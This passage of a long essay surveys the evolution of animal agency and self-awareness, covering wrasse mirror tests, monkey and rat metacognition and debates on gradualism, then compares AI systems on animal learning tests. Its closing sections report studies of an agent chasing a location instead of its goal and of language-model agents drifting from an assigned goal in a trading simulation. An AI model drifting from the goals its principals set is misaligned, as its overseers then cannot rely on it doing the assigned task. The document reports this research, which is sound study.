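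### A fish that passes

Cleaner wrasse, a reef fish, have produced the most surprising results. In a 2019 study, Masanori Kohda, Alex Jordan and others injected a brown mark under the skin of each fish's throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Many fish scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove irritants. Three of the four marked fish swam to where they could see their throats in the mirror, then scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank.

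Critics proposed several simpler explanations, which the 2022 study by Kohda and colleagues tested on new fish. In the standard version of the test, all 14 fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The injection itches | a brown mark with the mirror covered | none of the 14 fish scraped |
| Any new mark causes scraping | blue and green marks, with a mirror | none of 6 fish scraped, though all 6 did so with a brown mark |
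| The sight of any marked fish causes scraping | a marked neighbour behind glass | none of 6 fish scraped |
| The fish has only learned to ignore a rival in one place | a mirror in a new position | none of 6 fish attacked it |

A deeper injection, which probably did hurt or itch, made fish scrape equally often with and without a mirror. This suggests the usual mark was not irritating enough to cause scraping by itself.

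Gallup suggests another explanation. The brown mark looks like the parasites that wrasse eat, so the wrasse may mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite and scrape its own throat to show that fish what to do. The neighbour experiment counts against this, because a wrasse that scrapes as a signal should also scrape when it sees a real marked fish. Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* reports that Gallup also objects to using a mark that wrasse are "hardwired" to notice. But the test needs a mark that the animal cares about, and an instinct to remove parasites from others does not explain why a fish would scrape itself.

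A fish might pass the mirror test without any lasting image of itself, by noticing that its reflection moves exactly when it does. A photograph doesn't move, so Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed photographs to ten wrasse. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers about equally, around 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mirror test, they attacked their own photograph 1.4 times on average and a stranger's 20.2 times. The difference depended on the face, since they attacked their own face on a stranger's body 2.1 times and a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

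The fish might simply have come to regard that face as a harmless neighbour. To test this, the team showed eight unmarked wrasse photographs of marked fish. Six scraped their throats after seeing their own photograph with a brown mark. None did after seeing a familiar fish with the same mark, or their own photograph without one. The effect was small in most of the fish, with one making 14 of the 22 scrapes and three scraping only once each. In *Self-awareness in fish?* (2023), the psychologist Morin objects that some unknown mechanism might explain the results without a mental image, and that such an image would be a tiny part of self-awareness anyway.

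Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasse before the fish had seen a mirror. Most attacked their reflection at first. All of them then tilted and darted in front of the mirror while watching it, and six scraped their throats within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must already have had a sense of self, because learning one would have taken longer.

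Speed is weak evidence for this, since box jellyfish learn to avoid a striped wall within eight minutes. The 2025 result also raises an older problem. In 2022, five of nine wrasse without mirror experience scraped their throats. Kohda and colleagues said this could count for or against self-recognition, because an animal should not understand a mirror the first time it sees one. They wanted to compare these fish with unmarked fish seeing a mirror for the first time. The 2025 experiment had no such group, so some of the scraping may be a reaction to the mirror itself.

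### Gallup's divide and de Waal's layers

Gallup defines self-awareness as "the ability to become the object of your own attention", and thinks a species either has it or lacks it. On his view, an animal that can think about itself can use its own experience to work out what others know and feel, so self-recognition marks a wide mental gap between great apes and other animals. He can point to macaques, which are fairly close relatives of apes but fail to recognize themselves despite ample opportunity to learn.

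De Waal argues that complex abilities evolve from simpler ones in small steps, and compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer. Many animals that fail the mark test are not completely confused by mirrors. Macaques and grey parrots use them to find hidden food. Capuchin monkeys may not have recognised themselves in a mirror, but they did not treat the reflection as a stranger. From the first time they saw a mirror, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much.

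The wrasse are a problem for both views. If they recognise themselves, the ability is not confined to great apes and does not need a large brain. Gallup can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting the results. His best reason for doing so is that one research group in Osaka and its collaborators produced all the wrasse studies, and nobody else has replicated them. His signalling theory fits the evidence less well, since the fish did not scrape at the sight of marked neighbours or photographs of them.

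In 2019, de Waal put the fish at the level of monkeys. He suggested that the injected mark might irritate a fish slightly, and that the fish, like the macaques with head implants, might need to both feel and see a mark to connect the reflection with its own body. The blue and green marks count against this, because they were made of the same material in the same place and would have felt the same. The photograph test is stronger evidence, because those fish had no mark to feel. De Waal's general claim that self-awareness comes in layers is compatible with these results, but a single scale from fish through monkeys to apes fits them badly, because the fish did better than the monkeys.

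Kohda and colleagues reject both views. In the 2025 review, they propose that vertebrates inherited an internal image of themselves from an early fish, and that most species fail the mirror test because researchers use marks the animals don't care about. Sogawa and colleagues put the origin at 450 million years ago or earlier. The proposal explains why a small-brained fish might pass a test that monkeys fail, but it risks counting every success as evidence while blaming every failure on the test. Marmosets are a difficult case. When experimenters marked them with chocolate cream, which they certainly cared about, some tried to lick it off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues concede that marmosets probably fail to recognise their own faces, though the animals can use mirrors to find food. They also accept that the evidence would fit internal self-images evolving separately in fish, birds and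 mammals.

### Monitoring one's own confidence

An animal that can tell how likely it is to be right can look again, wait, or avoid a risky choice. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, and it may matter more for agency than recognising a reflection does. The macaques that looked into a tube when they had not seen the food go in may have been using metacognition.

In 2001 Robert Hampton tested the memory of two macaques. He showed them a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose between a memory test and a small guaranteed reward. A correct answer on the test earned a better reward, and a wrong one earned nothing. On the other trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate when they chose the test than when they had to take it. They also declined the test more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture. They chose before the test pictures appeared,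 so they were not reacting to how hard the test looked.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal tried a similar method with rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to classify it as short or long. They got six food pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and three for declining the test. Some rats declined most often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long, and they were more accurate on difficult tests they chose to take than on those they could not decline.

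In 2008 J. David Smith and colleagues showed by simulation that a rat could do this without monitoring its confidence. Suppose the boundary is four seconds, and a rat has learned to answer "short" when a noise seems well under that, to answer "long" when it seems well over, and to decline in between. Its sense of time is imprecise, so a noise of 4.4 seconds seems like five seconds on one trial and four on another. When it seems like five, the rat answers "long" and is right. When it seems like four, the rat declines if it can and otherwise has to guess. So it will be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take, although it has only learned which response is rewarded most after each kind of noise.

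In a 2014 experiment by Armin Lak, Adam Kepecs and colleagues, rats classified a smell, then waited for a reward that came after an unpredictable delay. They tended to wait longer when they had chosen correctly. When the researchers silenced part of the frontal cortex, the rats chose just as accurately, but their waiting times no longer matched how likely they were to be right. This suggests that the brain uses a measure of confidence that is partly separate from the choice.

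The strongest evidence is from monkeys that applied the skill to a new task. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace taught two macaques to bet tokens on their answers. A high bet won or lost three tokens, and a low bet always won one. After learning to bet on judgements about what they saw, the monkeys also bet sensibly on a memory task, which a habit tied to particular pictures could not explain.

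In Perry and Barron's experiment, honeybees that left difficult trials also did so in a new task. But a bee could do this in both tasks by following a simple rule, such as leaving whenever two options seem about equally attractive. That rule does not easily explain how Hampton's monkeys could decline a test before they saw the options.

### Did the four abilities arrive together?

The mirror test gives each animal a pass or a fail, whether or not the underlying ability is all-or-nothing. The same six wrasse failed with blue and green marks and passed with a brown one, though their knowledge of themselves had presumably not changed in a few days. About 60% of the chimpanzees tested failed, and few people would conclude that most chimpanzees lack a self-concept that the others have. The result also depends on an animal's eyesight, its interest in the mark and its ability to reach it. A difference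 between species on the test therefore cannot show a difference in self-awareness, although the failure of macaques after years of exposure to mirrors suggests that they differ from chimpanzees in some way.

The four abilities do not seem to have evolved together. Macaques can monitor their memory and, according to de Waal, distinguish a computer cursor they control from one that moves by itself, but they fail the mirror test without help. Crickets and flies cancel out the sensations their own movements cause, and flies learn how far they can reach, but nobody has shown that either can recognise itself. Cleaner wrasse may recognise themselves, but no published test seems to have examined their confidence. Cancelling self-caused sensation is the most widespread of the four abilities and probably the oldest, while good evidence for the others is limited to a few scattered branches of the animal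 family tree.

Some of these abilities may have evolved from others. A fly works out its reach from the visual effects of its own steps, so its body map depends on linking movement to sensation. The wrasse may tilt and dart to check whether the reflection moves as expected from its own motor commands. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a wrasse first matches its movements to the reflection and only then forms an image of its face. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrasse that have passed the mirror test also have a mental image of their body size. A fish might then recognise its reflection without a new kind of self-model, using an old ability to predict the effects of movement and a memory for faces, which many social fish already have.

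## The case that minds emerged gradually

If a fish can recognise its reflection by using an older ability to predict the effects of its own movements, an animal can have part of what makes up a self without the rest. Gradualists think that minds in general arose this way. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex traits evolve through many small changes.
2. Agency and mind depend on complex traits, such as senses, memory and the control of movement.
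3. So agency and mind came by degrees, and some creatures along the way had them only in part.

Simple odds support the first premise. Suppose a trait needs ten genetic changes, and each turns up in one birth in 100,000. The chance that a newborn has all ten is 1 in 10⁵⁰, far too small to expect it in any population. But in a population with a million births per generation, about ten newborns will carry any given change, and if each change helps a little by itself, selection can spread them one after another. Doubling the whole genome is an exception, but it gives a lineage spare genes rather than a new working organ. Evolution by small steps can still be fast, and even an eye might evolve this way in a few hundred thousand years.

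The second premise is hard to deny for agency. An organism cannot adjust its behaviour to results without some way of sensing, remembering and moving. Even *E. coli* swims with a motor that contains more than 20 kinds of protein. For experience, the premise also requires materialism, the view that experience depends entirely on physical processes.

The inference from the premises to the conclusion is less certain. A plank lengthened by a centimetre a day grows gradually, but it is no use for bridging a two-metre stream until it is two metres long. Gradualists therefore have to show that minds are more like eyes, which are useful long before they can form a sharp image.

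### Godfrey-Smith's history

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, tries to show that experience emerged gradually, but most of his history is about how animals came to act. It begins with minimal cognition, which all known cells have. A cell senses conditions and responds in ways that serve its survival and growth. It may also combine several cues and keep some record of the recent past. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives a cell a point of view in a thin sense.

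Animals then had to reinvent these abilities for multicellular bodies, and nervous systems made that possible. He assumes that the first nervous systems mainly coordinated movement, in animals shaped roughly like today's cnidarians. Hydra fits this idea, because its nerve nets produce rhythms without an outside signal, and its fairly simple senses then modify those rhythms. Swimming jellyfish seem to have more integrated control.

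The next change came with bilaterians, especially in the Cambrian, when animals began to hunt one another and moving fast and seeing far became useful. A moving animal constantly changes what it senses, which biologists call reafference. This is a problem for a fly that has to tell its own turns from gusts of wind, but it also gives animals a way to explore. An animal that moves its head from side to side, for example, can judge distance because near objects shift more than distant ones. Even *C. elegans* has some circuitry that accounts for the effects of its own movements. Researchers have not found such circuits in cnidarians, though Godfrey-Smith thinks jellyfish may turn out to have them.

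He also draws on a 2020 review by Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer, who found that what an animal is doing is accompanied by patterns of activity across its whole brain, including areas that researchers usually regard as sensory. A sound or a touch therefore reaches a brain whose activity already reflects the animal's current action. These patterns appear in both vertebrates and invertebrates, and if the two groups inherited them from their common ancestor, they are older than the Cambrian. But it is not clear whether the patterns direct behaviour, track it, or both.

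On Godfrey-Smith's account, a nerve net that mainly coordinated movement gradually became the basis of "a richer form of agency and subjectivity". He thinks that anything that evolved to act as animals do would also act from a point of view, and that experience did not evolve to do a particular job. If he is right, the history of agency explains much of the history of experience.

Godfrey-Smith says much of this is best seen as an account of how things could have happened. The evidence is thinnest for the origin of nervous systems, because no living animal has a partial one. Placozoans come closest, but their ancestors may have had neurons and lost them. He still infers that nervous systems evolved slowly, based on the general premise about complex traits.

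The biologist Gáspár Jékely has proposed a possible intermediate stage, a "chemical brain" in which cells release many kinds of small molecules. Each kind affects only the cells with the right receptor, so cells can send specific signals without any wiring. Animals still use such signals alongside their neurons. These signals are slow over long distances because the time a molecule takes to drift grows with the square of the distance. A typical small signalling molecule takes about ten seconds to drift a tenth of a millimetre through water and about 17 minutes to drift a full millimetre. As bodies grew, even a few cells with long projections would have helped, so each step from a chemical to a wired system could have been useful.

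### Why bacteria and plants need not have minds

Godfrey-Smith gives two reasons why bacteria and plants need not have tiny minds, even if minds grew out of abilities that every cell has.

A gradual process can start late. Experience might depend on something that only vertebrates or mammals have, such as a global workspace, and that feature could have evolved slowly. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends a late origin of this kind, though he treats experience as either present or absent. He suggests that as animals gained more specialised circuits, they could combine them into more complex actions, but only if something coordinated the circuits toward a goal. This is also an account of how agency grew.

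The other reason is that a property can come in degrees without everything having a significant amount of it, just as height comes in degrees but short people are not tall. Unlike height, though, sentience does not fit on a single scale in Godfrey-Smith's view. He thinks each organism has its own collection of the features that make up experience in humans, so he would not give an organism a sentience score of 0.2 or 0.6, or rank plants somewhere between sponges and anemones.

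He compares this to how biologists' view of life changed. Viruses made it hard to keep arguing that a thing must be either alive or not, because they carry genes and evolve but have no metabolism of their own. Biologists can describe exactly which capacities of living things a virus has, and "alive" remains useful as a loose term.

The comparison with viruses works better for agency than for experience. Once we know what a virus does, few people think there is a further fact about whether it is really alive. Likewise, if we knew everything a plant senses, remembers and adjusts to, calling it an agent would add little. But many people think there is a further fact about whether a plant feels anything, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

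### Decisions built from old control loops

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposes building theories of behaviour by starting with the simplest mechanisms and adding to them in the order in which they evolved, as far as evidence from the animal family tree shows it. Most theories instead start with categories from psychology, such as perception and decision-making, and look for the parts of the brain that match. Cisek's example is feedback control, which he thinks gradually became more elaborate in vertebrates, producing the mammalian brain.

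A simplified history of this kind might begin with a loop that keeps an animal still while it feeds and sets it moving when the food runs out. Later loops steer it towards some things and away from others. When two loops pull in different directions, they compete for control of the body. This competition is already a simple decision, and it doesn't require a separate decision-maker.

An earlier experiment by Cisek and John Kalaska, published in 2005, supports this picture of decisions. They showed monkeys two possible targets in opposite directions, and only later gave the cue that identified the correct one. During the wait, cells in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, were active for both directions, so the monkeys' brains were preparing two actions before settling on one. After the cue, activity for the correct direction grew and activity for the other faded.

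This offers a gradual route across Tomasello's boundary between lizards and mammals. The number of options must jump from one to two, but the second option might at first be weak, or last only a moment before the stronger one suppressed it. Selection could then strengthen it over many generations. But Cisek's method cannot by itself show how large each change was, and some new loops may have expanded the range of what a lineage could evolve much more than others did.

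### A profile instead of a scale

If minds vary in many ways, a single ranking of species will be misleading. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, say that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They propose giving each species a profile with five dimensions:

- perceptual richness, or how much detail its senses provide
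- evaluative richness, or how finely it distinguishes good from bad
- integration at a time, or how unified its experience is at any moment
- integration across time, or how far it links the present with the past and future
- self-consciousness

Each dimension is a matter of degree. Self-consciousness, for instance, can mean distinguishing events in one's own body from events outside it, being aware of one's body as a lasting object, or being aware of oneself as the lasting subject of one's experiences.

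A profile is useful only if its dimensions can vary independently. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, suggested that they do. Some insects and spiders have sophisticated senses and complex behavior, but there was little evidence that they learn from the good and bad results of their actions. He thought this made sense for animals with short lives and a fixed set of tasks. Snails and slugs may be the reverse, with simple eyes but a rich sense of good and bad. When researchers paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock, the sea slug *Aplysia* later froze and stopped feeding at the smell alone.

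In 2022 the philosopher Walter Veit accepted Godfrey-Smith's example of slugs but rejected his example of insects, citing hunger, thirst and learning as signs that insects evaluate things too. Evidence that bees and flies stop responding to food they no longer want supports Veit. Godfrey-Smith had also found a report of a parasitic wasp that learned to use a butterfly's scent, and he warned that his contrast might exaggerate the differences. The contrast is therefore doubtful for insects, and for spiders it rests mostly on a lack of evidence so far.

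The same approach suits agency. Cleaner wrasse do better than macaques on the mirror test, while macaques can judge their own memory. A profile can record both facts without ranking one species above the other. But a theorist can always add another dimension to accommodate an awkward result. Profiles describe animals well, but they support gradualism only if researchers fix the dimensions in advance and then find intermediate cases on them.

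### Is a point of view all or nothing?

In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that consciousness does not come in degrees. A creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and they thought it either has one or does not, just as a country either belongs to the United Nations or does not, whereas a person can be more or less healthy. On their view, someone under mild sedation may be conscious of fewer things than someone fully awake, but is not less conscious.

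They were writing about anaesthesia and brain damage, but their claim has consequences for evolution. If a point of view cannot be partial, some creature must have been the first to have one, and its parents had none. A critic who accepts this claim can agree with everything Birch, Schnell and Clayton say about profiles and add that every species they describe is already conscious.

Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness need not be all-or-nothing, though he agrees that there is no single order from less to more conscious. Biological complexity has no single order either, yet organisms differ by degrees in the complexity of their genes, bodies and life cycles. He also thinks that a point of view can be more or less definite, and he distrusts intuitions about what experience could be like, because we know only human experience from the inside.

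United Nations membership is not a perfect example of an all-or-nothing matter. Membership is a yes-or-no legal status, but a state can have some of the rights that make it worth having without the others. The Holy See and Palestine, for example, are observer states that can speak in the General Assembly but cannot vote. Bayne and colleagues need a reason to think that a point of view is like the legal status rather than the rights.

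There is little reason to think that agency requires a point of view that is all or nothing. An animal acts from a point of view to the extent that it separates its own effects from other events, tracks where things are relative to its body, and acts on its own needs. Each of these abilities can improve gradually, as a fly's prediction of its own turns can. The argument that a point of view cannot be partial therefore applies only to experience.

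### Carruthers on the concept of consciousness

Carruthers also thinks that consciousness is all-or-nothing, but draws a very different conclusion. In The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he describes someone slipping under an anaesthetic who can hear only a faint mumble of voices. The experience is vague, but it is definitely an experience. As a review of his 2019 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he accepts that experiences can be more or less intense or detailed, but claims that a person is either having one or not.

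Carruthers argues that the human brain matches our concept of consciousness, which does not allow for degrees. He accepts the global workspace theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the systems for reporting, reflecting and thinking about one's own thoughts, and this broadcast either starts or does not. Other animals have some of these systems, or simpler versions of them, and lack others, so their minds resemble ours to different degrees and in different ways. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious, because nothing determines whether an all-or-nothing concept applies to them. He says the same of infants and some people with brain damage. He does not see this as a loss, because he thinks that once we know how an animal's mind works there is nothing left to find out.

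Birch replies in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* that Carruthers applies a double standard. Our ordinary concept implies both that consciousness has no degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers holds that science cannot challenge the first implication but expects us to give up the second. Birch adds that other animals may share a core broadcast mechanism that is definitely either present or absent, in which case there would be a fact about whether they are conscious. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, points out that Carruthers's argument extends easily to other cognitive theories of consciousness, and takes this as a sign that it proves too much.

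Godfrey-Smith answers that concepts change as people learn more, so we need not keep one that has no room for intermediate cases. This seems right, but if we revise the concept, we may no longer be answering the question people meant when they asked whether a fish feels anything.

None of this counts against gradualism about agency. Carruthers himself describes animal minds as varying by degrees along many dimensions, which is what gradualists believe. He objects only to using the word "conscious" for the intermediate cases.

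### A physical threshold

Another objection, which also applies to agency, is that small changes in a brain might add up until it begins to work in a new way, as water cools steadily and then freezes. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this could happen in principle but gives no example from the evolution of nervous systems.

A loop of neurons shows how a small change could produce a new ability. A signal that keeps 99% of its strength on each pass round the loop lasts for a few seconds but still fades. If the loop returns slightly more than it receives, activity grows until the neurons are firing as fast as they can, and continues after the input ends. An animal with such a loop could keep pursuing prey that had disappeared from view. Two lineages whose loops differed in strength by 2% might differ in whether they could hold on to a goal at all.

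This threshold would be less sharp in a real loop. Neurons are noisy, and in a small network a random dip would eventually end the activity. As the loop strengthened, the time the animal could hold its goal would increase rapidly, but it would not suddenly become unlimited. Agency also depends on much else, including how well the animal sees and how many actions it can choose from. These could keep changing slowly even if a threshold in one loop caused a sudden gain in one dimension of agency.

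There is evidence of thresholds in how human brains work from moment to moment. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene briefly flashed a digit and followed it with a mask after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. The brain's early response to the digit grew steadily with the delay, but its later response jumped at about the delay where people began to report seeing the digit. This supports Carruthers's claim that broadcasting in humans is all-or-nothing, but a jump within a fraction of a second in one brain does not show a jump between generations. The strength of the broadcast and the number of systems it reaches could both have increased slowly during evolution.

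### Should research start from evolution?

Gradualists infer what minds must be like from how evolution works. The philosophers De Weerd and Dung (2025) question whether this kind of inference is strong evidence. In *How to Live in the Moment*, they criticise what they call evolution-first approaches, which treat evolutionary considerations as an independent foundation for judging theories of consciousness. They think the main evidence has to come from experiments on people and other living animals.

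Their main example is Veit's theory. Every animal has to trade off competing actions, such as feeding and hiding, over its life, and Veit calls the difficulty of doing this "pathological complexity". He argues that it rose sharply in the Cambrian, when animals had many more ways to behave, and that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as a common currency for comparing options. De Weerd and Dung reply that this explains, at most, why animals needed to value different things on one scale. An unconscious system could do that too, and Veit gives no evidence that feelings do it better.

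Veit also uses gradualism to argue against the rival view that self-consciousness is the most basic kind of consciousness, on the grounds that self-consciousness could not have evolved gradually. De Weerd and Dung answer that the scheme of Birch, Schnell and Clayton already divides self-consciousness into degrees, and that one can probably describe any central aspect of consciousness as graded. If almost every theory is compatible with gradual evolution, the premise that minds evolved gradually does little to show which theory is right.

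Fossils do not solve the problem, because scientists interpret them by comparing them with living animals. The brains of some Cambrian arthropods resemble those of modern crabs and spiders, but we can infer from this what the fossil animals could do only if we know what such brains do today. De Weerd and Dung still give evolution an important supporting role. For example, if two lineages evolved consciousness separately and it does the same job in both, that is some evidence that the job is essential to consciousness.

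Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, calls this criticism an attack on a straw man. Biologists who study the evolution of the eye use data from human eyes, and no one says this makes their work non-evolutionary. He wants to add evidence about ancestors and their ways of life to the human evidence, which he thinks is less reliable for animals more distantly related to us. Both sides now accept both kinds of evidence, so they disagree only about how much weight each deserves.

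This dispute affects claims about agency less. De Weerd and Dung's strongest point is that evolutionary reasoning cannot separate conscious processes from unconscious ones that do the same job. That distinction does not matter for agency, because an animal that compares food and safety on one scale controls its behaviour better whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can also test control directly in living animals, though they must do so before they can say when an ability evolved.

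### Whether the two sides conflict

Gradualists and those who propose transitions partly agree. Barron and colleagues list five transitions but describe cognitive evolution as mostly incremental, and Ginsburg and Jablonka accept grey areas around each transition they propose. Godfrey-Smith, a gradualist, calls the evolution of the bilaterian body a "dramatic transition". A gradualist can also accept that some small changes in wiring greatly increased a lineage's evolvability. Only the claim that intermediates are impossible directly contradicts gradualism, and those who defend that claim apply it to experience.

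The two sides still disagree about the facts. If there were a few great transitions, many abilities should have appeared or improved together on the same few branches of the evolutionary tree. If agency grew separately along many dimensions, those changes should be scattered across the tree. Godfrey-Smith listed this as an open question in 2017.

If five abilities were each equally likely to arise in any of ten successive periods of a lineage's history, the chance that all five would arise in the same period by accident would be 1 in 10,000, so finding them together would be strong evidence that something linked them. But if researchers have tested so few species that they can divide the same history into only three equal parts, the chance rises to 1 in 81. Gaps between the tested species can therefore make separate changes look like one transition.

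The evidence so far is mixed. The abilities that involve a self-model are scattered, while the components of unlimited associative learning seem to occur together. Some of the abilities that make up agency may have evolved together because they depend on the same brain structures, and others may have evolved separately.

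## What AI systems show on the tests used for animals

AI systems do not descend from animals, so if they share an ability with bees or rats, they either developed it separately or learned it from human writing. Two kinds of system matter most here. A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and its training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

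### Learning in training and learning in conversation

Both kinds of system are networks of simple units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. Training changes the weights, but developers usually freeze them before releasing a language model, so what users type doesn't change them.

A frozen model can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains that "dax" means a red square, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of that conversation. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) uses this ability to study how a model's internal representations change as pairs of items are repeated, "without any parameter changes". The model no longer has the meaning of "dax" in a new conversation, whereas a bee that learns which flowers have nectar can still use that knowledge the next morning.

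*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) calls animal learning and a language model's use of context fundamentally different, but it also finds that both animals and models tend to give extra weight to surprising information.

*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) makes a more exact comparison using a simplified transformer, the network design behind current language models. The simplified version updates a running memory as it reads each new item. If the memory changes in proportion to its prediction error, the network shows blocking, as animals do, so a light that already predicts food prevents learning about a tone added later. If the memory instead strengthens every link between things that occur together, the network learns as much about the tone as it would have without first learning about the light. The error-correcting networks still showed blocking after they were trained.

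Unlearning also needs an error signal, because a rule that only adds links cannot weaken a link when the food stops coming. In animals, a response that has faded often returns after a rest. The simplest of these networks cannot reproduce this because they do not store a second, context-dependent memory that competes with the first. The networks are much simpler than Claude or GPT-4o, so these results show what a design makes possible but don't establish how those models learn.

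*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests conditioning in ordinary dialogue. In one task, a certain phrase appears together with a user's complaints about long answers, and the model passes if it answers briefly when the phrase appears in a new situation. Because the complaints are in English, the model can work out a rule from what the user wrote, whereas a rat cannot work out from a tone alone that food is coming. Passing would therefore not show that the model learned the link by conditioning.

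### The five components of unlimited associative learning

No published study seems to have run all five tests of UAL on a current language model. The table gives a provisional assessment based on how the systems work and on related experiments.

| Component | During training | Within a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | met | met |
| Compounds | met | probably met |
| Second-order | weak in the nearest test | probably met |
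| Trace | depends on the design | hardly applies, because earlier text stays available |
| Easy revaluation | not met | partly met |

A network with at least one layer of units between input and output can easily learn to respond differently to a compound than to its parts. In the rat's task, the tone or the light alone brings a shock, while both together bring food. If *t* and *l* are 1 when the tone and the light are on and 0 when they are off, then −(*t* + *l*) + 3 × max(0, *t* + *l* − 1) is −1 for either alone (shock) and +1 for both (food). A standard unit can compute max(0, *t* + *l* − 1), and training can find the numbers in the formula.

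The nearest evidence on second-order conditioning in language models comes from testing whether they can combine facts. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model on invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models could not combine the two facts to say where the person's spouse was born unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They did much better when both facts were in the prompt. So models combine links presented in the same conversation more readily than links learned at different times in training.

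In trace conditioning, the earlier event ends before the reward arrives, so the animal has to remember it, but a transformer has access to the whole conversation each time it produces a word. Models may use distant text less reliably than recent text, but that is more like overlooking a line in one's notes than forgetting a sound.

Revaluation most clearly shows the difference between learning from a prompt and learning through changes to the weights. A user can tell a model that a reward has lost its value, and the model's answers can change at once. Changing the weights takes more training, which may damage other skills. For example, DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level, had to learn each game separately and lost its skill at one when it trained on another.

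A language model can save notes to a file and read them in a later conversation, so it can keep a lasting record without changing its network. But the model has to look up the notes and interpret them again each time, whereas an animal's past learning changes how it sees a flower. Some agents that are not language models also learn without changing their weights. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) gives the example of AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that learns new tasks in a simulated world from a few examples.

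The philosophical paper *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) suggests another way to classify a model's learning. A step from one state to another is an association rather than an inference if only extinction or retraining with good and bad results, and not reasons, can directly change it. A good argument often changes a model's answer, but it may change only the input and not the steps between input and answer. On that reading, a language model might satisfy every item in the table and still have a purely associative mind.

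### Changing what a goal is worth

Reinforcement-learning agents show why psychologists use outcome devaluation. Suppose the left door of a maze leads to a room with a single box holding a prize worth 10, while the right door gives a prize worth 1 at once. DQN used a method called Q-learning, which adjusts the value of each action by a share of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the current value of the action, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available next. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, each update corrects half the error, and all values start at zero. On the first visit through the left door, the box's value rises to 5. On the second, the left door's value rises to ½ × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, although the door has never given a reward. The agent now prefers it to the right door, which is worth 1.

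If the experimenter replaces the prize with a penalty of 10, the agent goes left three more times before the left door's value falls below 1. A rat that had learned elsewhere to dislike the prize could switch doors on its first choice. R-Max, another algorithm, plans ahead using a table of where each action leads and a table of rewards. Changing one entry in the reward table makes the left door worth −9, so the agent goes right at once.

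However, the learning method used in training does not determine how the finished system behaves. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many versions of the two-stage choice task that psychologists give people. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which does not build a model of the task. After they froze the network's weights, it still responded to rare and common transitions as a learner with a model would, because it had learned a way of learning that relied on changes in its activity.

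Other agents have kept pursuing the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles, so it had kept its skills, but it was heading for a place rather than the coin.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect more capable systems to know the results of their actions. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that its choices reveal that model. For example, suppose a lever gives a pellet 30% of the time, and an agent must bet on whether ten presses will give at most *r* pellets or more than *r*. The chance of getting 2 or fewer is about 38%, and the chance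 of getting 3 or fewer is about 65%, so a good agent bets on more than *r* when *r* is 2 and on at most *r* when *r* is 3. The point where it switches shows roughly what it has learned about the lever. The proof does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, and it does not show that an agent consults its model as it chooses. That is also unproven for rats looking down the arms of a maze.

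### Goals in language models

No published study seems to have given a language model a full outcome-devaluation test. The closest is *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which gave agents a main goal in a simulated stock-trading task. Some then spent a while pursuing a different goal as a means to the main one. The longer they did this, the further they tended to drift from the main goal when they should have returned to it. Both their trades and their stated goals showed the drift.

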